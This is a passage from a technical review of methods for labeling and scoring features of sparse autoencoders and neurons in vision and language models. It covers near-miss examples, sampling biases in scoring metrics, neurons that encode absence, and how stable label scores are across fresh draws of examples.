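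With near misses, the 600 labels included an average of 529 different ones, compared with 390 without. This shows that the labels became more specific, but not that they became more accurate. Better evidence of accuracy comes from a test of how closely each label's similarity to new images tracked the feature's activation on them. This correlation improved significantly for all but one of the explainers, and by more than 18% for the one that gained most.

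The benefit was smaller when the researchers added the proposed labels to a long list and let an automatic method choose the best one. They generated pictures of each chosen label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature, as a share of its maximum. With their own selection method, proposals based on near misses scored 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher than those based on top images alone. Neither comparison included random silent images, so the results don't show how much of the benefit depends on the silent images being similar to the top images.

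### When a near miss is too near

Bouanani and colleagues also use near misses to choose between candidate labels. An image-text model turns each top image into a vector p and its near miss into a vector n, both of length 1. The method subtracts what the two share:

v = p − γ(p · n)n

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. Suppose a feature responds to cartons, but its top images show cats in cartons. To simplify, let p be 0.6 × carton + 0.8 × cat, where "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular directions. The near miss shows only a cat. Before the subtraction, "cat" matches p better than "carton" does, by 0.8 to 0.6. With γ = 1, the subtraction removes the entire cat component and leaves 0.6 × carton.

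A real feature had spiders in nearly all its top images, and methods that used only those images labeled it "spider" or "garden spider". The new method also used the near misses, which showed insects and spiders without webs, and labeled it "spider web". Pictures generated from that label activated the feature strongly, while pictures of spiders did not.

But the subtraction can also remove what the feature responds to. For an elephant feature, the near misses were other animals in similar landscapes. Full subtraction removed most of what elephants share with other animals, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a kind of plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant". On photographs of skin lesions, the top images and near misses had an average similarity of 0.96 out of 1. When the only candidate labels were the eight diagnoses, full subtraction gave worse labels than using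 the top images alone.

Near misses can similarly mislead an explainer when a feature is unreliable. Tian and colleagues found features that failed to activate on many texts that closely resembled their exemplars. If such a feature activates on only half the texts about watermelons, a search for similar silent texts will find the other half. An explainer that must rule out any concept in the silent examples will then reject "watermelons", which may be the best short label.

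Language model researchers also use near misses to challenge existing labels. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) find that automatic labels tend to be too broad. To disprove such labels, they look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Delisle and Tan include near misses when they score labels, as does *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026).

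### Which of two similar images activates the feature?

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of these kinds of evidence in *From Activation to Intervention*. They trained SAEs on two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and the general collection ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations of model and collection, they tested 1,000 features on five pairs of new images each, making 5,000 pairs per combination.

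The two images in a pair were more alike than 99% of random pairs, but one activated the feature strongly and the other at most 15% as much. GPT-5.6-Terra had to say which image activated the feature more, so guessing would succeed half the time. It received one of five kinds of evidence:

- **Label:** one sentence that the same model had written from the top images.
- **Top:** images with high activations, with the active regions marked.
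- **Top and edited:** the top images, plus versions in which the researchers had reduced or increased the feature.
- **Top and bottom:** the top images, plus images with the lowest activations.
- **All images:** top, bottom and edited images together.

To make the edited versions, the researchers changed the model's internal vector h for each of the image patches where the feature was most active:

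new h = h + (γ − 1) × activation × decoder direction

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and a γ above 1 amplifies it. A separate network then turned the changed vectors back into a picture.

| Images and model | Label | Top | Top and edited | Top and bottom | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
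| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0% | 64.3% | 65.4% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5% | 67.4% | 68.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Average | 63.6% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 71.7% | 72.7% |

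Adding bottom images to the top images helped in every case, by an average of five percentage points. Adding edited images instead of bottom images helped by less than one point on average. Even with all the images, GPT-5.6-Terra was wrong on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Bottom images, the ones with the lowest activation, helped by four to seven points on birds and cars but only about two on ImageNet. A likely reason is that an SAE feature is zero on most images, so many images tie for the lowest activation and the bottom images may differ little from random images on which the feature is zero. In a bird collection, such an image still shows a bird and is therefore fairly similar to the images that activate the feature, while in ImageNet it could show something unrelated, such as a teapot.

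These results concern a model that looks at the images directly. Gu and colleagues also tested written labels on 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3. Labels based on top images led to the right answer for 62.9% of the pairs, and labels based on top and bottom images for 67.3%. This is the most direct evidence here that images on which a feature stays silent improve its label, although it covers only one model and one image collection. Adding edited images to the top and bottom ones raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when GPT-5.6-Terra saw the images themselves, but it did not improve the labels (67.1%), apparently because a single sentence could not convey everything the images showed.

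Researchers cannot use bottom images to tell apart two properties that appear together in the top images and are both missing from the bottom ones. For one bird feature, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have responded to a prominent tail or to birds in flight. When the researchers amplified the feature, the tail turned whiter, which supports the pale-feather reading.

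When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the image model, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, so some edited pictures may have shown something other than the feature's meaning.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

Some neurons are more active when a particular thing is absent. The invented tiger neuron described earlier is an example, with a score of max(0, stripes − 2 × metal). Its top images would show stripes without metal, but they would also lack teapots, trombones and thousands of other things. A researcher could not tell from the images that the missing metal is the only one of these absences that affects the score.

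In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. The neuron needs a negative connection from whatever detects the concept, and something else to activate it when the concept is missing. Stripes do this for the tiger neuron, but a constant could also do it.

The researchers trained a tiny network to tell whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colors. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel for red and blue and a negative one to a channel for green. The image patches that most activated this output showed other colors, and only the least activating patches showed green.

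Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies, the first of which is to look at the least activating inputs. Researchers have to rank these inputs before the network replaces negative values with zero. Otherwise, an office desk unrelated to the tiger neuron and a metal fence that strongly suppresses it would both score 0. The same applies to SAE features, because the encoder also replaces negative sums with zero.

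The second remedy is to compute relevance to a class on images of other classes. Photographs of Irish setters rarely contain a spaniel's snout, so they cannot show that the snout counts against "Irish setter". In photographs of spaniels, the snout can have negative relevance to the setter output.

To look for such neurons in ordinary image classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron or channel in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. They report the average activation afterward:

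| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

Hesse and colleagues found that the least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches for all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. They conclude that most channels and neurons encode absences.

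Their definition is broad, however, because a neuron qualifies if anything suppresses it even slightly, and the researchers had searched for the patches with the lowest activations. For VGG-19 and ResNet-50, the activation is an average over the whole picture, so a patch can lower it just by producing low values at its own position, without weakening the response to anything else. The counts show that suppression is widespread in these layers, but they don't show that absence is an important part of every channel's meaning. The effect was much smaller in the middle layers of ResNet-50.

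Hesse and colleagues also looked at what suppresses individual channels. One channel that helps ResNet-50 recognize Border collies responds least to patches showing Leonbergers, another dog breed. The channels they examined often supported one class and were suppressed by similar classes. A label such as "Border collie" would leave out the suppression.

Such an omission can matter in practice. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colorful patch and no malignant one did. They then used a standard method to stop the network from using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they put patches beside malignant lesions instead, the network recognized only 17% of those lesions, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer. When the researchers also penalized the patch's negative relevance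 to the "malignant" output, the figure rose to 43%.

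## How the examples used for scoring can favor a wrong label

A poor label can score well if the test inputs are badly chosen. For instance, a test that uses only strongly activating inputs measures only recall, so even "living thing" would get a perfect score for the "pets" neuron. Adding inputs that don't activate the neuron should prevent this, but it often fails when researchers add only a few and pick them at random.

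### Half strong, half random

In 2023, OpenAI scored its labels by computing the correlation on a small set of texts rather than a whole corpus, because simulation takes a lot of compute. The set combined the texts that activated a neuron most with some random texts. Researchers call this top-and-random sampling.

An invented example shows how it distorts a correlation. In a corpus of a million texts, a feature has an activation of 1 on the 1,000 texts that mention watermelons and 0 on all others. Another 9,000 texts mention other fruit, and 500 of the watermelon texts are recipes. Suppose a scorer applies every label perfectly, predicting 1 where the label fits and 0 elsewhere. If the feature fires on a fraction p of the texts and a broader label fits a larger fraction q that includes all of them, the correlation is

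r = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

When a label is too narrow, p and q are swapped. The test set has 25 top texts, 12 of them recipes, and 25 random texts.

| Label | Correlation on all texts | Correlation on 25 top and 25 random texts |
|---|---|---|
| "watermelons" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "fruit" | 0.31 | Usually 1.00 |
| "watermelon recipes" | 0.71 | 0.56 |

"Fruit" scores worst of the labels on the full corpus, but it usually ties with the correct label on the small set. Only 0.9% of texts in the corpus mention other fruit, so there is an 80% chance that none of the 25 random texts in the small set does. Even if one does, the correlation falls only to 0.96. The feature fires on one in 1,000 texts in the corpus but on at least half of those in the small set, so scoring on the small set gives recall far too much weight.

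Scoring on the top texts can also fail to show that a label is too narrow. If recipes activated the feature slightly more than other watermelon texts, all 25 top texts would be recipes, and "watermelon recipes" would score 1.00.

EleutherAI describes the same bias at the level of tokens. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't", a simulator given a label that mentions only "stop" can predict activation on every "stop" and still achieve a high correlation.

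Chen measured how much of a simulation score depends on telling the two kinds of text apart. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top texts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts and nowhere else, without using the label or the words, had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it did not see the order of the texts. But a label that identifies the right kind of text can get much of the available score, even if it is wrong about which tokens matter.

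### Two tests for a metric

The bias can also come from the metric, the formula that turns the scorer's answers into a number. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Each metric compares two lists, one with the feature's activation on every input and one recording whether the label fits that input.

Oikarinen and colleagues damaged the second list in two ways. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the correct list's positive entries, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds as many false positives as there are true ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed only if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. This requirement applied to real neurons in vision and language models and to simulated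 neurons that matched a concept exactly.

They ran a separate comparison on neurons whose meaning is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how well the metric ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Ranking of known meanings |
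|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
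| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Of the 18 metrics, only the first five in the table passed. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without first subtracting each list's average. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. IoU divides the number of inputs that both activate the feature and fit the label by the number that do at least one.

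### Why rare features cause failures

Recall fails the extra-labels test because it doesn't count false positives, which are inputs that match the label but don't activate the feature. Most of the other failures happen because a feature fires on very few inputs.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the activating inputs that the label fits and the silent inputs that it doesn't fit. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of inputs and the label is initially perfect. The extra-labels test then puts false positives on a fraction p/(1 − p) of the silent inputs, so the score falls by half of that:

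fall in balanced accuracy = p / (2(1 − p))

If the feature fires on 10% of inputs, the score falls by 0.056. If it fires on 0.1%, the score falls by only 0.0005, even though the feature doesn't fire on half of the inputs that now fit the label. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

This matters for SAE features because most of them activate rarely and detection is usually scored by balanced accuracy. In the watermelon example, if the silent texts were chosen at random, a perfect scorer would give the label "fruit" an expected detection score of 0.995.

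The mean activation difference has the opposite problem, because it hardly changes when a label covers only half of the inputs it should. The metric is the average activation on inputs that fit the label minus the average on inputs that don't. If a random half of the fitting inputs are marked as not fitting, the first average stays about the same. The second barely rises, because the few activating inputs added to it are mixed with a huge number on which the feature doesn't activate. Precision fails for a similar reason. Tests on generated text have the same weakness, since the generator's prompt identifies only some of the inputs that fit the label.

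Even correlation barely penalizes false labels when it is computed on a mix of random inputs and the inputs that activate a neuron most. For simulated neurons that fire on 1% of inputs, adding false labels lowered the ordinary correlation score by 0.148 on the 0-to-1 scale, but by only 0.003 when the score used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains the high error rates that *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported for GPT-4's labels, even among the top 0.6% of neurons.

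In practice, a label that is too broad usually names a wider category, such as "animal" for "dog", rather than covering extra inputs at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random extra labels with such categories, the results were almost identical.

However, the tests are only a minimum requirement, and they do not sort metrics perfectly. Precision fails them badly but ranked known meanings almost as well as F1, perhaps because most of the wrong candidates named entirely different things. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations can change the score considerably. Neurons in a final layer may also differ from those in the middle of a network. The clearest result is that correlation, calculated with the same formula, had a ranking score of 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

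### Oversampling with a correction

Researchers can include more strong activations than a random sample would contain, as long as they correct for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, do this with importance sampling. They give each sampled input the weight

weight = chance of selection in a uniform sample / actual chance of selection

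and use the weights when estimating the correlation over the whole collection. An input that they were ten times as likely to pick therefore counts a tenth as much.

Weights alone would not fix the watermelon test, because each of the 25 random texts would represent about 40,000 others, and the estimate would swing widely depending on whether one of them mentioned a pear. The researchers avoid this by favoring images that activate the neuron or that seem to fit the label, according to an image-text model that takes little compute. For the label "fruit", pictures of pears would then appear often in the sample, each with a small weight. With roughly one-thirtieth as many images, this method was about as accurate as uniform sampling.

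Human error also makes rare concepts harder to score. The crowd workers in this study made mistakes on about 13% of images. If a concept appears in only one of 1,000 images, a worker with that error rate would wrongly report it in about 130 of the others. The researchers therefore combined several ratings of each image with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear, which reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of their comparison from $108,000 to $720.

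### Silent texts that activate a similar feature

Another remedy is to replace random texts on which the feature doesn't fire with near misses, called hard negatives. Delisle and Tan tested labels for SAE features from eight language models on both kinds of text. Their hard negatives were contexts in which the feature didn't fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction did. If one feature fires on watermelons and the other on melons in general, the hard negatives for the watermelon feature would include text about cantaloupes.

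Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote labels and scored the other's. The score is the probability that the scorer rates a context that activates the feature higher than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The table shows the average scores for 100 randomly chosen features from an ordinary SAE on each model.

| Model under study | Qwen's labels, random | Qwen's labels, hard | Mistral's labels, random | Mistral's labels, hard |
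|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

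Hard negatives lowered every score, on average removing 30% to 40% of the margin above chance. Many of these labels apparently describe the general area in which a feature fires but don't distinguish it from similar features.

The choice of silent texts also affects which labels seem better. Qwen's labels for Gemma 2 9B score 0.83 and its labels for GPT-2 score 0.75 when the silent texts are random, but both score 0.68 when they are hard negatives. The advantage of Qwen's labels over Mistral's also disappears with hard negatives. The original gap may not have come from the labels, though, because the scorers differed too.

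An accurate label can still score low on hard negatives. If the feature fails to activate on some texts that fit the label, those texts may be among the hard negatives, and the test will count the scorer's correct answers as errors.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* explains why scores that use random texts where the feature doesn't fire can't show whether a label identifies a particular feature. Of the paper's hand-labeled features, 82% shared their exact label with at least one other feature. If two features with the same label fire on the same test texts, they get the same detection score, even if they fire differently on other texts.

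The paper proposes a stricter test called discrimination scoring. For each feature, researchers would find the eight or so other features that most often fire on the same texts. They would then ask a scorer to compare a text that activates only the original feature with one that activates only a neighbor. A label such as "plural nouns" that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. The author estimates that this test would require roughly 32 times the resources of one detection score, and has not tried it.

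The paper also proposes dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This is easy to compute but much too crude. It would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101, even though the 101 features with that label are spread over many layers and two models, where several features could reasonably have the same meaning.

### Clues in how test examples look

A scorer could in principle do well without using the label. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Because 91% of the activating examples were centered on the strongest activation, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

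Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code, and their exact positions in silent examples are uncertain. With randomly placed marks, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969, because silent examples had an average of 3.6 marks and activating examples had 1.9.

These rules show that a high score is possible without a good label, but they don't show that the language models used such clues. Only 16 examples per model could have revealed whether it relied on the middle token, and they showed no sign that it did. Chen also found that the average simulation score for 49 features fell from 0.478 on the stored examples to 0.331 on text cut at random positions. The features' order stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The two sets also differed in length and in the share of text that didn't activate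 the feature, so the position of the activation may not explain the whole drop.

Chen found a more direct leak in delphi, EleutherAI's current software for writing and scoring labels. Delphi uses the same random seed to pick the exemplars and the test examples. In the tests Chen built with it, the explainer had already been shown 10 of the 50 activating examples for each feature.

### Four scores instead of one

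Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that no single score can show why a label fails. They use a language model to measure four things:

- **Clarity:** whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** whether existing texts that fit the label activate the feature more than those that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly all fit the label. This is close to what recall means here.
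- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about what the label describes.

One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because few of the existing texts could have shown it to be wrong. It scored low on clarity because texts written about belts seldom activated the feature. Together, the scores suggest that the label is too broad, which neither responsiveness nor purity would have shown.

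Puri and colleagues also examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, written by an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. Many of these labels had low purity, meaning that the neurons also responded strongly to things the labels did not describe. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Training an explainer to maximize one score can therefore produce labels with faults that the score does not measure.

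For responsiveness and purity, the language model rates 500 existing texts. Fifty come from the strongest activations, and the other 450 come in equal numbers from four bands of the activation ranking: the bottom half, the next quarter, the next fifth and the top 5%. This covers the range well for a neuron that is active on most texts. But if an SAE feature fires on one text in 1,000, it is inactive on 98% of the texts even in the top band. The sample would then contain 50 strong activations, about two other activations and nearly 450 texts on which the feature is inactive, which is similar to top-and-random sampling.

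FADE also provides a comparison of ways to prompt the explainer. The figures are averages for 1,000 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B.

| Change | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 exemplars to 50 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| From no worked examples in the prompt to 20 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| From marked tokens to numerical activations | 0.57 to 0.59 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
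| From Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o as explainer | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.73 |

Showing the explainer ten times as many exemplars helped only a little. One likely reason is that they were all chosen at random from the same narrow pool, the 1,000 texts out of about 89 million that activated the feature most. Puri and colleagues did not test other sampling rules. Of the four changes, only the choice of explainer clearly affected faithfulness, with the weakest model scoring 0.10 and GPT-4o 0.17.

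### When every label scores near chance

A test can also underrate good labels, for instance if the scoring model is too weak. When Puri and colleagues had several models rate the same texts, Llama 3.2 1B agreed with GPT-4o on only 21% of the texts that GPT-4o considered clear examples of a label, while GPT-4o mini agreed on 79%.

The cause is harder to identify in *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 forum post that labeled 40 SAE features of Gemma 3 27B in three ways. One method used each feature's top five texts, and the other two used written descriptions of the model's internal state on those texts. All three scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing.

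The post attributes the result to the choice of examples. A weak scorer is an unlikely explanation, because the scorer was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The labels came from the texts ranked first to fifth, while the activating texts used to test them ranked sixth to fifteenth. For one feature, the top three texts were about selling things on the website Redbubble. A label about Redbubble would fail on the seventh text, which was a software release note, and the eighth, which was about an Indian bandit.

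This may explain some of the failures, but probably not all of them. The labels that Paulo and colleagues wrote from the strongest contexts had a median detection score of 0.72 across the whole activation range, which should be a harder test. The features in the forum experiment may have been unusually hard to describe, or there may have been a mistake in the procedure. Scoring a few features with well-established meanings in the same way would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

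## Do labels and scores survive a fresh draw of examples?

If a researcher repeats a labeling procedure with new exemplars chosen by the same rule, the label and its score should stay much the same. If they don't, they depend partly on which exemplars happened to be drawn. Most of the studies so far drew exemplars for each feature only once, so they can't show how much chance affected their labels and scores.

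To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly labeled SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Corpus:** the Pile, C4 (a collection of cleaned web pages), Wikipedia, or code from GitHub.
- **Draw:** five random draws of ten exemplars, each from the 100 excerpts that most activated the feature.
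- **Explainer:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original label or one of three paraphrases.

In every case, Gemini Flash scored the labels on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

### Reading an intraclass correlation

To measure how well scores held up, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

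The variance within a feature comes from repeated scores for that feature. The ICC is 1 if each feature's score stays the same across repeats and scores differ between features. It is near 0 if two scores for one feature differ as much as scores for two different features.

Suppose two metrics each score three features on two draws:

| Feature | Metric 1, draws 1 and 2 | Metric 2, draws 1 and 2 |
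|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.8 |
| C | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2 |

With two draws, the usual estimate is (B − W) / (B + W). W is the variance of a feature's two scores, averaged over the three features. B is the variance of the three features' average scores, doubled because averaging two scores halves their random variation. With the doubling, B and W are about equal when the features don't really differ.

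For metric 1, B is 0.18 and W is 0.005, so the ICC is 0.95. For metric 2, B is 0.08 and W is 0.072, so the ICC is 0.05, although both columns contain the same six numbers. An ICC estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

### Scores that changed with the draw

By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. The table lists the values for Pythia first and Apertus second.

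| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

After a fresh draw of examples, a feature's earlier simulation and purity scores did not predict its new ones, and its earlier detection score predicted the new one poorly. Fuzzing scores were slightly more consistent across draws but were unreliable even when only the label's wording changed. They averaged about 0.53, barely above chance, so there may have been few real differences between features to measure.

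Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the ten best-scoring features from each draw. They divided the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear on either list, then divided the result by the value expected from random lists, so 1 means chance. For simulation scores, the result was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus. The Pythia figure amounts to roughly one shared feature for every three pairs of lists. Someone who picks the "most interpretable" features for closer study would therefore pick almost entirely different ones after a new draw. When the labels were paraphrased, the lists of best detection scores typically shared nine of their ten features.

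In the paper's text, the draw of examples accounts for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%, but an appendix table gives 50% and 2%. These percentages cover only the variance due to the draw, corpus, explainer, wording and architecture, and leave out differences between features. Even so, a researcher who compares two SAE designs using one draw could easily mistake a lucky draw for a better design.

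### Did the label change, or the test?

A new draw in this experiment changed both the exemplars used to produce the label and the texts used to test it. A low ICC could therefore reflect changes in the quality of the labels or of the tests.

The test alone can make a large difference to a label's score. For one Pythia feature, three of its five draws led to the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while the detection score was 0.65 all three times.

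The average scores also suggest a problem with the tests. Over the five draws, Pythia's average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and Apertus's was 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. The effects of lucky and unlucky exemplars should largely cancel out over so many features and would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in two unrelated models, so something about each draw must have affected most features at once. Perhaps a shared random seed put the excerpts in the same order of strength for every feature, and the scorer tended to give earlier excerpts higher numbers.

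These shifts alone lower the ICC. They would have limited it to about 0.56 for simulation even if every Pythia feature had kept its position relative to the others. But they don't explain everything, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the ten best features unchanged, and the top-ten lists overlapped no more than expected by chance.

The tests were also very small. Detection used ten activating and ten silent texts per feature, and Pythia's average score over the draws was about 0.62. If every feature had that true score and the scorer's answers were independent, chance alone would give the measured scores a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual standard deviation within a draw was 0.05 to 0.06, so nearly all the apparent differences between features could be noise. Simulation may have had a similar problem, because the prompt in the appendix specifies one number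 per text instead of the usual one per token.

When van der Ben and colleagues kept the same test texts and changed only the wording, simulation and detection were reliable. Detection also remained reliable when a different explainer wrote the label from the same exemplars. Both results suggest that much of the instability came from the tests, but neither shows how much a label changes when its exemplars change.

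Chen's comparison of Neuronpedia's stored examples with randomly cut text comes closer to isolating the effect of the test, because it kept the labels for the 49 GPT-2 features the same. Randomly splitting each set in half gave estimates of 0.93 and 0.89 for the highest rank correlation one could expect between the sets. The actual correlation was 0.73, so the two sets disagreed somewhat more than noise would explain, but the rankings did not collapse as they did in the other study.

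Choosing between labels for one feature was harder. Chen scored 105 labels for these features, and the best label on one set was also the best on the other for 36 of the 49. But the best label also differed between two halves of a single set for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as it differed between the two sets, so ten stretches of text per feature were too few to determine which label was best.

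A better design would vary the exemplars and the test set independently. A researcher could draw five sets of exemplars, generate a label from each, and score all five labels on five separate test sets. Differences between labels on the same test set would then come from the exemplars, and differences between test sets for the same label would come from the test examples.

### Would embedding similarity notice a lost meaning?

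Van der Ben and colleagues argue that the labels stayed similar while their scores changed. As in PRISM, they measured label similarity as the cosine similarity between the labels' vectors, which averaged 0.89 across draws on Pythia and 0.88 on Apertus.

The similarity scale is compressed, so even unrelated labels can score high. One Apertus feature received four labels from four corpora: titles and headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions with "by", and assembly code. These labels have no obvious common meaning, but their average similarity was 0.81. Paraphrases, which should mean the same thing, averaged about 0.95, so 0.89 is roughly halfway between unrelated labels and paraphrases.

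The similarity measure can also miss errors caused by a poor choice of exemplars. One Pythia feature was labeled as bacterial species in the context of infection when the exemplars came from the Pile, and as computer viruses when they came from code. A person who read only one of these labels would miss one of the two topics the feature seems to respond to. Yet its labels had an average similarity of 0.86, higher than the 0.84 for a typical Pythia feature across corpora.

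Labels sometimes changed between draws. Another Pythia feature was labeled "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" in one draw and "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" in another, even though its five labels had an average similarity of 0.88. Labels can therefore change in important ways despite high similarity, and these changes may cause some of the instability in the scores.

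### Stable averages, unstable features

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of corpus hardly mattered, which seems to contradict these results. They compared labels for an SAE on Gemma 2 9B using the web collection RedPajama and the Pile. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile, and the median embedding scores were 0.67 and 0.69.

However, a median describes the whole group of features. If half the features fall from 0.9 to 0.6 when the corpus changes and the other half rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the median stays the same even though every score changes. Something similar happened on Pythia, where the average detection score was between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora but the ICC was only 0.15. Paulo and colleagues can therefore be right that the corpus matters little for judging an SAE as a whole, even if it matters a great deal for a single feature.

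On Pythia, a fresh draw from the same corpus gave a detection ICC of 0.18, hardly better than the ICC across corpora. A change of corpus also changes the test texts, so small tests would produce low agreement even if every feature meant the same thing everywhere. The low ICC across corpora therefore doesn't prove that features mean different things in different corpora, as the neurons in the BERT study seemed to.

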